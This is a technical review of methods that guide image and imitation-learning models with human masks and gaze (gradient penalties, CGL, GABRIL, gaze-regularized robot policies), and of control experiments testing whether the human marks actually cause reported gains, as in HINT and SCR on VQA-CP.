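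| 0.45 | 2.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.81 | 1.00 |
| −0.9 | 0.2 | 3.43 | 1.00 |

If the correlation disappears, the error rises to 1.81 out of 2.0. Of this, 1.00 is unavoidable without x₂, and the other 0.81 comes from the extra weight on x₁. If the correlation reverses, the model's error is 17 times that of one that always predicts the average. The unconstrained model makes no errors in any of these cases. The constraint therefore makes the model rely on x₁ as a stand-in for x₂, which is the kind of reliance it was meant to prevent.

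In the invented version of *Seaquest* where the sky reddens, an agent forbidden to use the oxygen gauge would likewise learn to surface when the sky was red. It would then run out of air in the released game, where the sky doesn't redden.

A soft penalty gives only limited protection against this mistake. In a linear model, the gradient with respect to x₂ is its weight, w₂, so the penalty is λ × w₂² and the best value of w₂ is 0.19 / (0.19 + λ). With λ = 0.19, the setting at which the error and the penalty are equal after training, w₂ falls to 0.5 and the weight on x₁ rises to 1.45. If the features had been uncorrelated in training, the same penalty would have left w₂ at 0.84. A small penalty therefore mostly preserves a required feature that has no substitute, but it is enough to make the model shift weight to a good substitute when one exists.

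A correct but incomplete mask can also shift the problem to features it doesn't cover. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) tested the gradient penalty on photographs of skin lesions. About half of the harmless lesions had a colourful patch beside them, and the masks covered these patches.

| Group | Accuracy without a penalty | Accuracy with the gradient penalty |
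|---|---|---|
| Harmless, with a patch | 96.5% | 99.0% |
| Harmless, without a patch | 55.9% | 67.1% |
| Cancer | 79.6% | 63.2% |

The penalty helped with harmless lesions that had no patch, but the model missed many more cancers. The average of those two groups fell slightly, from 67.8% to 65.2%, which suggests that the model mainly became more likely to answer "harmless" rather than better at recognising cancer. Heo and colleagues point out that the photographs with patches also showed lesions at a consistently smaller scale. This may make those photographs easy to recognise even when the model ignores the patch, and masking the patch can't remove the difference in scale.

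### A small gradient does not mean an unused feature

The gradient measures only how the output would change if a feature changed slightly. Suppose a brake light is always either off (0) or fully on (1) in the training data, and a model's output for braking is 3t² − 2t³, where t is the brightness of the light. The output is 0 when the light is off and 1 when it is on, so the model relies on the light completely. But the slope, 6t − 6t², is zero at both values, so the penalty is zero on every training example.

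Heo and colleagues prove that, for a family of regression functions, the output can still vary with a forbidden feature even if the gradient with respect to that feature is zero at every training point. The variation is small only if the functions are very smooth. Developers get this smoothness in a neural network by raising λ₂, the setting that keeps all the weights small, but this also makes the model less responsive to the features it needs.

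They found signs of this in a harder version of the digit test, where half of each image showed a digit and the other half was a decoy that gave away the answer in training. After training with the gradient penalty, the typical gradient on the decoy half was only 0.0023, but that was still 26% of the gradient on the digit half, because the model had become less sensitive to both. A developer who checked only the decoy half would have thought the penalty had worked almost perfectly. Accuracy on test images with misleading decoys was 72.5% with the penalty and 15.1% without any penalty.

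Their alternative is to change the masked features by larger amounts during training and require the model to keep giving the right answer. This would penalise the brake-light model if the changes were large enough to turn the light on or off. On the images with decoy halves, one version of this method reached 68.1% alone and 96.9% when combined with the gradient penalty.

Random changes work poorly when there are many forbidden features, because the changes tend to cancel out. Heo and colleagues show this for a linear model with D forbidden features that each equal the answer and one permitted feature that is slightly noisy. The permitted feature's share of the total weight is K / (K + D), where K is larger when the feature is less noisy. If K is 10, the share is 50% with ten forbidden features and 2.5% with 390, which is about half the number of pixels in a small image of a digit.

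*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) keeps the gradient penalty but applies it to the largest gradient within a set distance of each training example. In the brake-light example, the slope halfway between off and on is 1.5, so a penalty that covered the whole range would detect it. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for large networks, so the paper uses approximations, one of which calculates an upper limit on the gradient.

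The table compares that version with the original penalty. The worst-group figure is the lowest accuracy for any group of images, such as harmless lesions without patches.

| Dataset | Measure | No penalty | Original penalty | Upper-limit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with corner patches | Average | 63.9% | 92.2% | 97.0% |
| | Worst group | 22.4% | 85.4% | 94.7% |
| Diseased and healthy leaves | Average | 70.8% | 74.5% | 82.7% |
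| | Worst group | 52.5% | 64.8% | 82.3% |
| Skin lesions | Average | 82.0% | 72.5% | 85.4% |
| | Worst group | 51.7% | 63.0% | 71.5% |

The original penalty clearly worked on the digits, but the results were less convincing on real photographs. On the leaves, where the masks covered the background, worst-group accuracy varied by about 20 points between training runs. On the skin lesions, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy by almost ten points. Ghitu and colleagues found that the penalty had made the model insensitive to the lesions as well as the patches. The newer version did better on all three datasets, and on the digits it kept its advantage when most of the masks were missing.

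### Good and bad features in the same place

Like a highlight, a mask marks a region of an image rather than a property, so penalising a model for using a traffic light's pixels discourages it from using the light's colour as well as its housing. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained models with masks drawn by experts. The masks helped when test conditions differed from training conditions, but moving a model's saliency map closer to the expert's mask did not reliably indicate that the model would generalise better. They suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a location in the image.

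For example, one hospital's tissue images are pinkish and another's are more purple. If one hospital sends mostly cancerous tissue, a model can use the tint to predict cancer. The tint covers the same pixels as the cells, so masking it would mask the whole image.

Developers can instead penalise something other than single pixels. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) uses a method that scores combinations of features, so a developer can penalise interactions between features as well as the features themselves. RR-ClArC, which Dreyer and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares the network's internal activity for images with and without the unwanted property, such as pink and purple tissue samples of the same class. The difference gives a direction, v, in the space of internal activity. The penalty is the square of the gradient along v, so it can suppress the network's use of tint without suppressing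 its use of cell structure, as long as the network represents the two separately.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested RR-ClArC and four other correction methods on small datasets with strong spurious features. They did not retest the original pixel penalty. Most of their training sets had 800 images, and the rarest kinds, such as cancerous tissue with the "wrong" tint, appeared only eight times.

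With correct labels for the unwanted property, RR-ClArC improved average accuracy across the groups in eight of nine tests. In one version of the tissue task, the average rose from 55.3% to 81.3%, but in the other, where the tint was less strongly related to cancer, it fell from 75.4% to 75.1%. The gains were small when the task was to tell whether a person's hair was blond and the unwanted property was gender, perhaps because gender shows in many facial features at once.

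The method was very sensitive to its settings, and the researchers had little data for choosing them. Most validation sets contained only two images of each rare kind. With four groups, getting one more of those images right raises the average group accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, so a poor model can be chosen by luck. Ross and colleagues advise balancing the terms of the loss, which avoids this problem but doesn't show whether the mask is right.

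Mistakes in the annotation may have mattered too. One task was to judge the maturity of ovarian follicles without relying on their size. RR-ClArC raised average accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with correct size labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with labels from an automatic method. More than a third of the follicles that method identified as small and mature were wrongly labelled. Part of the drop is probably due to chance, because in a simpler task where the automatic labels were almost perfect, switching to them improved the result by seven points.

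Counterfactual knowledge distillation, the most consistent method in the study, alters each image until the model changes its answer, then asks an expert whether the right answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training set with its original label. This method had the best average in six of the nine tests. Like the procedure for finding different classifiers, it relies on people recognising a bad reason when they see one, rather than on listing irrelevant features. However, a second model trained on unbiased data took the expert's place in the study, so the results don't show how well human experts would do.

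### Masks from how the data were made

A program that creates training images can also record where each part came from. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (Nagano, Fujii and colleagues, 2026) uses such records as masks. If a program pastes part of a photograph of a sparrow into a photograph of a gull, it can record which pixels belong to which bird. The method then penalises the gradient of the "sparrow" score on the gull's pixels and the gradient of the "gull" score on the sparrow's.

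They also used an image generator to change the background of a photograph while keeping the bird. They compared the images before and after to get a mask of the changed pixels, and penalised the model for responding to these.

| Training method | Waterbirds | CUB (200 bird species) | iWildCam (wild animals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 62.2% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| With edited images | 71.4% | 71.7% | 83.5% |
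| With edited images and the penalty | 80.7% | 72.0% | 84.4% |

The penalty helped most on Waterbirds, a dataset built to link the type of bird to the background. The gains on the other two datasets were about one percentage point or less. In a separate test of locating birds, random masks did worse than the recorded ones, which suggests the location of the penalty mattered.

Nagano and colleagues also tested inaccurate masks by enlarging or shrinking the bird's region by up to 30%. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on both bird datasets. This is reassuring about careless outlines, which are a mild kind of error. Losing some pixels along the edge of a bird does little harm because their neighbours carry much the same information. Forbidding a model to use the only view of a distinctive beak, or the only oxygen gauge on a screen, could do much more harm.

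These masks save annotators a great deal of work, but whoever writes the instructions for the image generator still has to judge that the background is safe to change. That is true by design in Waterbirds, but in a wildlife survey that always used the same cameras, the habitat could remain a good clue to the species, and the penalty would teach the model to ignore it.

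## Training a model to look where people look

A developer who trains a model on gaze records has to decide how to treat the parts of the screen that people didn't look at. Players seldom look at the oxygen gauge in *Seaquest*, so a method that treats unwatched regions as irrelevant will push a model away from a feature it needs. The main methods treat these regions differently, and one penalises their use even though its designers meant to avoid this.

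### Gaze as part of the input

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *AGIL*, trained one network to predict where a player would look and a second to predict the player's action. The action network receives an unchanged copy of the screen and a copy in which each pixel is multiplied by the predicted gaze at that point, which darkens everything away from the gaze. They kept the unchanged copy because players also use things they remember, which the darkened copy might lose. The action network can therefore still use the oxygen gauge even when the predicted gaze is elsewhere.

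Adding gaze raised the cloned agents' scores in all eight games, from 3% in *Freeway* to 1,144% in *Breakout*. In *Seaquest* the score rose from 252 to 789. Some of these gains may come from information about movement. The action network receives a single frame, which doesn't show which way a ball is travelling, while the gaze network receives four. The predicted gaze can therefore pass that information to the action network, even during play.

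Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning*, used gaze to control dropout, a technique that switches off random units of a network during training so that it can't depend too much on any one of them. They made units far from the driver's gaze more likely to be switched off. The best setting in their driving simulator dropped 70% of the units where nobody looked and none at the centre of the gaze. After training, the network multiplies each unit by its probability of being kept instead of dropping units at random, so an unwatched region keeps 30% of its signal. This happens after each of the first two layers, so only about 9% gets through both. Later layers can partly compensate with larger weights, so a required feature outside the gaze is weakened but not lost.

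On tracks outside the training data, predicted gaze reduced the steering error by 23.5% compared with ordinary dropout, and real gaze reduced it by 28.3%. On tracks in the training data, the methods did about equally well. Using a fixed spot at the centre of the image, where drivers mostly look, worked less well on the new tracks than using either kind of gaze. When the network drove the simulated car, the average distance between infractions rose by 58.5%.

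AGIL and gaze-modulated dropout both need a gaze map whenever the model is in use. Nobody is wearing an eye tracker then, so a second network has to predict the gaze, and its mistakes affect the visual information the policy receives.

### A loss meant to leave other regions alone

*Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* uses gaze only during training, through an extra penalty called the coverage-based gaze loss (CGL). The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of maps, called channels, that respond to different patterns. CGL combines the channels into one map by taking a weighted sum at each position. It then converts the sums, fᵢ, into shares that add up to one:

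pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σ exp(fⱼ)

The gaze map, g, also adds up to one. Leaving out a tiny constant, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence that Guo and colleagues used to compare agents with people:

CGL = Σ gᵢ log(gᵢ / pᵢ)

Training minimises (1 − α) times the ordinary cloning loss plus α times CGL, where α sets the strength of the gaze constraint.

Positions that the player didn't look at have gᵢ = 0, so they add nothing to the sum. Activity there still affects the loss, contrary to the paper's conclusion, because the shares have to add up to one. When all the gaze is on one enemy, splitting the model's attention evenly between the enemy and the oxygen gauge raises the loss from 0 to log 2, or about 0.69.

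The derivative of the loss with respect to fᵢ is pᵢ − gᵢ. Where the player didn't look, this is pᵢ, which is always positive, so CGL pushes activity down at all those positions, and most strongly where the model attends most. CGL penalises the model much more for missing positions the player looked at than for attending to extra ones, but it isn't a pure coverage constraint because it penalises both.

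The penalty on extras can still be very small. Suppose that on the 21 by 21 map used in the cloning experiments, f is 10 at the enemy, 5 at the gauge and 0 everywhere else. The loss is then about 0.026, and the gauge accounts for less than 0.007 of it, so a network can respond to the gauge half as strongly as to the enemy with almost no penalty. The loss becomes serious only when the gauge's value approaches the enemy's, reaching 0.70 when both are 10.

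Combining the channels makes it easier for the network to keep responding to the gauge, because CGL uses only their weighted sum, while the rest of the network reads each channel separately. If the network can learn the weights, it can give a weight of zero to a channel that responds to the gauge, and CGL will have no effect on that channel. The paper's statement that CGL adds no learnable parameters suggests that the weights are fixed. If so, the gauge's channel does count, but the gauge adds little to the loss as long as its total stays well below the enemy's. The network can therefore keep a second feature that the task requires, although nothing in the loss protects it.

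The same gap means that a low CGL doesn't prove the policy uses what the player looked at. One channel could reproduce the gaze map while the policy relied on the others. To check for this, the researchers blurred parts of the screen and measured the effect on networks they had trained with CGL to estimate reward. In a *Breakout* example, the network relied on the ball, as the player did, but in a *Ms. Pac-Man* example, it didn't rely on both of the places the gaze map marked.

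### GABRIL and its proof

*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) explicitly uses a matching constraint. It averages the absolute activity of all channels at each position, converts the averages to shares as CGL does, and penalises the squared difference between those shares and the gaze map. If the gaze map is 1 at the enemy and 0 at the gauge, and the model splits its attention evenly between them, the penalty is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, half of which comes from attending to the gauge. Averaging makes the constraint less strict in practice, because one channel out of, say, 64 can respond to the gauge without changing the average much.

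Their gaze map also includes where the player looked in nearby frames. Earlier looks represent short-term memory, and later ones are included because people often look next at something that is about to matter. In the Atari games, the weight of a look falls by 30% with each frame of distance, so a look ten frames away keeps less than 3% of its weight. At 10 to 20 frames a second, ten frames last at most one second. If a player checks the oxygen gauge every ten seconds, the map would leave the gauge almost unmarked for most of the game.

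The argument for GABRIL starts from an assumption about what controls gaze. Let s stand for the causal factors, which an ideal player needs to choose an action, and t for the confounders, which are everything else that shapes the screen. The assumption is that changing the confounders doesn't change where the expert looks:

P(g | do(s, t)) = P(g | do(s, t′))

The policy has two parts. An encoder, ψ, turns the screen, o, into internal features, and a second function, f, chooses an action from them. Suppose that some function φ computes the gaze map exactly from the features, so that g = φ(ψ(o)). Suppose also that φ is invertible, so that the gaze map determines the features. The action is then

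f(ψ(o)) = f(φ⁻¹(g))

Since the confounders don't affect g, they can't affect the action either. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call such a policy robust to the confounding variables.

But the right-hand side contains nothing about the screen except the gaze map, so the policy must treat any two screens with the same gaze map the same way. Red and green traffic lights can produce identical gaze maps, and when they do, the policy can't stop for one and go for the other. If a *Seaquest* player watches the same shark whether the oxygen tank is full or nearly empty, the policy can't learn to surface only when it's nearly empty. The proof shows that the policy ignores the confounders, but not that it responds to the causal factors.

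Banayeeanzade and colleagues concede most of this. They accept that experts sometimes get distracted, which breaks the assumption. They note that a policy that always takes the same action would also count as robust, and that an encoder that kept only gaze information would be robust but lead to bad actions. They therefore want the features to contain more than the gaze map does, which means φ isn't invertible in practice. The proof requires an invertible φ, so it doesn't cover the policies they train, and the support for GABRIL comes from its experiments. They also say GABRIL is not designed for the copycat problem, in which a policy repeats the expert's previous action.

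### What CGL gained

With 15 minutes of *Atari-HEAD* recordings per game, CGL beat ordinary cloning in 19 of 20 games, with an average gain of 95.1%. *Montezuma's Revenge* accounts for more than half of that average, because its score rose from 100 to 1,200. Without it, the average gain is 42%. With all 300 minutes per game, CGL beat ordinary cloning in every game, with an average gain of 86.2%.

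The researchers also tested whether AGIL's extra parameters could explain its gains. They gave its network two ordinary copies of the screen, so it was the same size but had no gaze information.

| Method | Average gain over cloning, 15 minutes | 300 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| CGL | 95.1% | 86.2% |
| AGIL | 10.1% | 52.3% |
| AGIL's network without gaze | 1.0% | 28.4% |

With 300 minutes of data, the larger network alone produced more than half of AGIL's gain. CGL adds no parameters, so a larger network can't explain its result.

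A second control replaced the gaze maps with maps of movement, made by subtracting the first of four frames from the last. The researchers ran it with behavioural cloning from observation (BCO), in which the learner sees the expert's screens but has to infer the actions. With 300 minutes of data, gaze maps improved on plain BCO by an average of 343.6% and movement maps by 212.9%. The difference comes from *Centipede*, where the gain was 4,460% with gaze maps and 1,894% with movement maps. Across the 16 other games with figures for both, the average gain was 108% for each. With 15 minutes of data and *Centipede* left out, gaze maps did modestly better, with an average gain of 131% compared with 112% for movement maps.

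The BCO agents were also too weak for a good test. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the agents trained with gaze and those trained with movement scored exactly 210 in all 30 games, which suggests they had learned the same fixed routine. The control therefore doesn't rule out that CGL helps mainly by drawing attention to moving objects. Drawing attention to movement wouldn't help with a display that players rarely look at.

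To test for causal confusion, the researchers printed the previous action on the recorded screens, as de Haan and colleagues had done. On average, ordinary cloning lost 47.8% of its score and CGL lost 34.0%. Much of that difference comes from *Enduro*, where CGL's tiny score rose from 4.2 to 8.3, a gain of 98%. Without *Enduro*, cloning lost 46.6% and CGL lost 40.9%. CGL lost a smaller share than cloning in 11 games and a larger share in eight, so the evidence that it reduces causal confusion is fairly weak.

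The *Atari-HEAD* players never saw the printed number, so it could not have attracted their gaze. This design guarantees GABRIL's assumption that gaze does not change with the confounder. But a driver can see a real dashboard light and may well glance at it, so the assumption may not hold there.

### GABRIL's results and a method without gaze

Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded 1,160 minutes of new gameplay, along with the players' gaze, across 15 Atari games. They compared GABRIL with the earlier gaze methods and with OREO, a method by Park and colleagues that uses no human marks. They trained eight models for each method and game, and tested each model 100 times.

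OREO first trains a network to describe each part of the screen with a code from a fixed list, so that parts showing the same object tend to share a code. Then, while training the policy, OREO picks codes at random and hides every part of the screen that has them. This keeps the policy from depending too heavily on any one object, whether an enemy or a spurious number in the corner.

| Method | Uses gaze | Average gain over cloning, normal games | Previous action shown |
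|---|---|---|---|
| GABRIL | Yes | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| OREO | No | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| Gaze-modulated dropout | Yes | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| AGIL | Yes | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| CGL | Yes | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| GABRIL with OREO | Yes | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| GABRIL with gaze-modulated dropout | Yes | 22.7% | 32.7% |

In the normal games, GABRIL did no better on average than OREO, a method that needs no eye tracker. It did better than OREO when the screen showed the previous action as a number. Gaze can help there because it distinguishes the number from the rest of the game, while OREO hides both at random. The two methods also worked better together than either did alone, which suggests that they help in different ways.

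GABRIL did not help in every game. In the normal versions of *Assault*, *Enduro* and *Road Runner*, it scored less than 4% below ordinary cloning. In the versions of *Road Runner* and *Up'n Down* that showed the previous action, it made almost no difference. It also removed only part of the confusion. Averaged over the 15 games, showing the previous action reduced the score by 30% for ordinary cloning and by 22% for GABRIL.

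In the normal version of *Seaquest*, the average score rose from 506 to 675 with GABRIL. Both scores are a tiny fraction of the *Atari-HEAD* players' average. Like the agents of Guo and colleagues, these agents are therefore too weak to show whether a matching constraint keeps a good agent from learning to read the gauge.

For driving, the researchers used 200 demonstrations of ten CARLA simulator tasks with a high potential for causal confusion. GABRIL improved the driving score, which combines measures such as route completion and collisions, by 8.2% on routes from the training data and by 8.5% on routes with new weather and lighting. It did best of the methods they compared, but they left out OREO because it trained too slowly. They also trained only one model per method, so some of the difference could be luck.

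### Why CGL gained 95% in one study and 1% in another

The choice of games explains only part of the gap. The two studies share 11 games, not including *Montezuma's Revenge*. On those 11, CGL's average gain with 15 minutes of data was 45% in its own paper and 2% in the GABRIL paper.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues made new recordings because ordinary cloning did badly on *Atari-HEAD* in their preliminary experiments, and they thought the players might not be good enough. The players' scores don't support this explanation. Zhang and colleagues had recorded AGIL's players with the same kind of pausing, and the players' best scores were higher than those from earlier studies in all eight games. The cloning results don't clearly support it either. Ordinary cloning with all 300 minutes of *Atari-HEAD* data in the CGL paper outscored ordinary cloning in the GABRIL paper in six of the 11 shared games.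 This comparison is rough, because the GABRIL agents had about 77 minutes of data per game and played a harder version that sometimes repeated the previous action.

Good players can still be hard to copy if they play in different ways. In the CGL paper, increasing the data from 15 to 300 minutes lowered ordinary cloning's score in *Alien* from 1,575 to 694. The smaller set came from a single session and the larger one from every session for the game, so the learner may have averaged conflicting habits. Results may also vary so much between training runs that a comparison based on few runs is unreliable.

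Differences in tuning probably matter more. The cloning agents in the CGL paper saw only one frame at a time, so they could not tell which way anything was moving. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tuned every method, including the number of frames the agent saw. A stronger baseline leaves less room for gaze to improve performance. The CGL researchers also tried seven values of α. If they kept the value with the highest game score, they were comparing the best of seven CGL agents with a single ordinary one, which would favour CGL even if gaze had no effect.

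The GABRIL paper's figure is probably the better guide to what CGL adds to a well-tuned agent, since it averages eight training runs per game. But the paper proposes a rival method, and more effort may have gone into getting good results from that method than from CGL. Running both losses on both sets of recordings with the same code would help explain the gap.

### Better overlap and better performance

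More recent work applies the same idea to models that combine images with language. These models divide each image into patches and compute how much attention to give each one, so developers can compare the attention directly with a gaze map. Reports often present both an increase in the overlap between the model's attention and human gaze and an improvement in the model's task performance. Because the loss rewards overlap, the increase in overlap mostly shows that the training worked, and only the improvement in task performance shows that the gaze was useful.

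Pani and Yang (2025), in *Gaze-VLM*, trained models to describe what a person wearing a camera was doing or would do next. They swapped the two maps in the KL divergence:

Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / gᵢ)

This changes which error gets the larger penalty. Suppose the gaze map puts 99.9% of its weight on an enemy and 0.1% on the gauge, and the model splits its attention equally between them. The divergence is about 0.7 in CGL's version and about 2.8 in this one. This version heavily penalises attention to places where people rarely look, so it acts more like a constraint that excludes those places.

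In the paper's tests, the share of the model's ten most-attended patches that fell within the gaze area rose from 42% to 68%. The similarity between the best model's predictions and the reference descriptions rose from 0.65 to 0.75, where 1 is identical. Making the constraint ten times stronger lowered the similarity to 0.74. The paper suggests that too strong a constraint may keep the model from using relevant regions that people didn't look at.

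Robots give a clearer measure of success, because they either complete the task or don't. In *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Pani and Yang (2026) returned to CGL's version of the divergence. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. Few robot datasets include gaze, so Pani and Yang used a network to predict it. On ten simulated tasks of picking up a bowl from different places, the share of predicted gaze that fell on the model's ten most-attended patches rose from 19% to 51%, and the success rate rose from 85.9% to 95.5%.

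Most of that improvement came from two of the ten tasks. Success rose from 50% to 100% when the bowl was next to a plate and from 70.3% to 100% when it was on a wooden cabinet. It fell from 100% to 91.3% when the bowl was on a cookie box and from 80% to 73.3% when it was in a drawer.

*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used real gaze instead of the predicted gaze. Twenty people operated a two-armed robot through a screen while an eye tracker recorded where on the camera image they looked. The researchers tested the trained robot on 18 real tasks, such as opening a rice cooker and putting a pill in a case, with 100 attempts per task and method. Average success rose from 48.1% to 58.6%, and every task improved, by 3 to 25 percentage points.

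The gain was 11.0 points under familiar conditions and 10.0 points when the researchers moved objects, changed their appearance or added distractors. If gaze had helped mainly by keeping the robot from relying on spurious features, the gain should have been larger under the changed conditions. Gaze may have helped more by showing the model where to find small objects and contact points.

Both robot studies varied the strength of the gaze constraint. The first column below averages four sets of simulated tasks, and the second averages six of the real tasks.

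| Strength of the gaze constraint | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 59.5% |
| 0.001 | 90.8% | 73.5% |
| 0.01 | 82.2% | 58.0% |
| 10 | 41.6% | 38.0% |

The strongest constraint produced the worst robot performance in both studies, even though it should bring the model's attention closest to human gaze. A developer who chose the strength by measuring overlap with human gaze would therefore risk making the robot much worse. The useful range is also narrow, since raising the strength from 0.001 to 0.01 removed nearly all of the gain in simulation and all of it on the real robot.

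An experiment with blurred images gives more direct evidence that the regions people don't look at matter. Pani and Yang kept the simulated robot's images sharp near the predicted gaze and reduced the detail elsewhere. The success rate fell to 78.5%, compared with 85.9% for the model trained without gaze. They suggest that the robot had lost useful context, such as the shape of the table and the surfaces supporting the objects.

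The source of the attention map mattered too. On the six real tasks, success was 59.5% with no constraint on attention. It fell to 49.5% with a map that spread attention evenly over the image and to 55.5% with one that favoured the centre, so beating these maps is not a demanding test. Predicted gaze is a harder comparison. It raised success to 67.2%, compared with 73.5% for real gaze, so a developer without an eye tracker could have obtained about half of the improvement.

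Even the real gaze data was incomplete, because operators saw one camera view at a time and Pani and colleagues had to work out where each look would fall in the other views. In a check on five tasks, this succeeded for 71.0% of images from the right wrist camera and 79.4% from the left. For the rest, the program used a map that favoured the centre, which had made the robot perform worse when the researchers used it alone. Better matching between cameras might therefore increase the benefit of real gaze.

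## Checking whether the human marks caused the improvement

A model trained on gaze or highlights may improve for reasons unrelated to what people marked. The added penalty makes the training data harder to fit closely, which can help on its own. Developers also tend to train the new version longer and try more settings for it. A gain therefore doesn't show that the marks were right. To find out whether the marks mattered, a developer has to repeat the training with different ones and keep everything else the same.

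### The controls, in order

1. Random marks. Give each region a random importance and train as before. If the gain remains, the content of the human marks didn't cause it. This control comes first because it is cheap and can settle the question by itself.
2. Inverted marks. Mark what people left unmarked, and unmark the rest. Random marks agree with human ones in some places by chance, while inverted marks disagree as much as possible. If they do better than the human marks, people may have omitted something the task requires.
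3. Marks shuffled between examples. Give each example the human marks from another one. Shuffled marks keep habits that all the marks share, such as a preference for the centre of the image, but lose their connection to the particular image.
4. An unrelated regulariser of similar strength. A regulariser is a change to training that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Choose one that uses no marks and lowers training accuracy by about the same amount.
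5. Tests with and without distribution shift. Compare all the versions on new examples that resemble the training data, and again on examples where a suspected spurious feature no longer predicts the answer.

Every version should get the same amount of tuning, including the one without marks. Some projects need further controls, such as the movement maps in the CGL study, to test particular explanations.

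### A test set that reverses the answers

The best-known use of these controls is in visual question answering, where models answer questions about pictures. Models can often do this without relying much on the picture. Wu and Mooney (2019) report in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* that "tennis" is the answer to about 40% of questions that begin with "what sport", and that models therefore learn to give that answer whatever the picture shows.

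*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) introduced a dataset called VQA-CP to expose this habit. It rearranges existing questions so that the common answers in the training set differ from those in the test set. For example, "tennis" might be the most common sport in the training set and "volleyball" in the test set. All the existing models the researchers tried were much less accurate on the new split.

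Among yes-or-no questions, most training answers are "no" and most test answers are "yes". Suppose, for illustration, that each majority is 70%. A model that always answers "no" scores 70% in training and 30% in the test. If it loses this habit and guesses at random, its test score rises to 50%, although it has learned nothing about pictures. Any method that disrupts what the model learned in training could produce such a gain.

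### How HINT and SCR use the marks

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, proposed a method called Human Importance-aware Network Tuning, or HINT. An object detector first divides the picture into regions. HINT then scores each region using the VQA-HAT maps, which people made by sharpening blurred photographs:

human importance = inside / (inside + outside)

Here "inside" is the average strength of the marks within the region, and "outside" is the average elsewhere. The model's own importance score for a region, α, is the gradient of the right answer's score with respect to the numbers that describe the region, added together. The loss compares the two rankings:

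HINT loss = Σ |α(r′) − α(r)| + λ × task loss

The sum covers every pair in which people rank region r above region r′ but the model does the reverse. Suppose people rank a ball above a racket and the racket above the crowd, while the model scores the ball 0.2, the racket 0.5 and the crowd 0.1. Only the ball and racket are in the wrong order, so the sum is 0.3. Inverting the marks puts the crowd first and the ball last, so the sum becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. HINT is a matching constraint on rankings because it penalises the model when an unmarked region outranks a marked one.

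Wu and Mooney's method, Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR), needs only a set of six candidate objects that includes at least one a person would use. Let S(a, i) be how strongly the probability of answer a responds to object i. One part of the loss is

min over marked i of Σ max(S(right, j) − S(right, i), 0)

where the sum covers every unmarked object j. This part is zero once a single marked object matters at least as much as every unmarked one, so it is close to a coverage constraint.

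The other part of the loss deals with wrong answers. In one example, a man is eating a banana, but the model answers "hot dog", the more common answer in training, while relying on the region that contains the banana. For up to five wrong answers that the model prefers to the right one, SCR adds

Σ w(a) × (S(a, v) − S(right, v))

Here v is the marked object that matters most to the right answer, and w(a) is small for wrong answers close in meaning to the right one. Training then reduces how much the banana contributes to the answer "hot dog".

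HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP by about 7 percentage points, which Selvaraju and colleagues took as a sign of better visual grounding (reliance on the relevant parts of the picture). SCR reached 49.5% when the candidate objects came from people's written explanations and 48.5% when they came only from nouns in the question and answer, so the explanations added at most about one point.

### The same gain from the wrong marks

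In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated both methods with human, inverted and random marks. The table gives averages over five runs. The last column is for models trained and tested on VQAv2, a dataset without the reversal.

| Method and marks | VQA-CP, training | VQA-CP, test | VQAv2, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no marks | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
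| HINT, human | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| HINT, inverted | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| HINT, random | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| SCR, human | 75.9% | 49.1% | 61.3% |
| SCR, inverted | 75.7% | 49.2% | 59.1% |
| SCR, random | 70.0% | 49.1% | 61.4% |
| Penalty with no marks | 78.0% | 48.9% | 62.6% |

Drawing new random marks for every pass through the data gave nearly the same test scores, 48.1% for HINT and 49.2% for SCR. On the VQA-CP test, the differences between human, inverted and random marks were not statistically significant, but every version clearly beat the ordinary model.

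The penalty in the last row treats every possible answer as wrong, including the right one. If the model gives the right answer probability p, the combined loss for that answer is −log p − λ log(1 − p), which is lowest when p = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, that is a probability of 0.5 instead of 1. Shrestha and colleagues applied this penalty to only 1% of the training examples, and it still produced a gain of 8.8 points.

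They conclude that HINT and SCR help by making the model rely less on answer patterns in the training set. The results by question type support this. HINT with human marks raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 41.1% to 65.2%, but on questions whose answers were neither yes-or-no nor numbers, accuracy rose only from 47.2% to 47.5%. On VQAv2, where the training patterns still work, both methods lowered accuracy.

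They also point to the fall in training accuracy, arguing that a properly grounded model would do well on both sets. This is weaker evidence than the controls, because if a model stops using a pattern that works in training, its training accuracy will fall unless the picture provides the same information.

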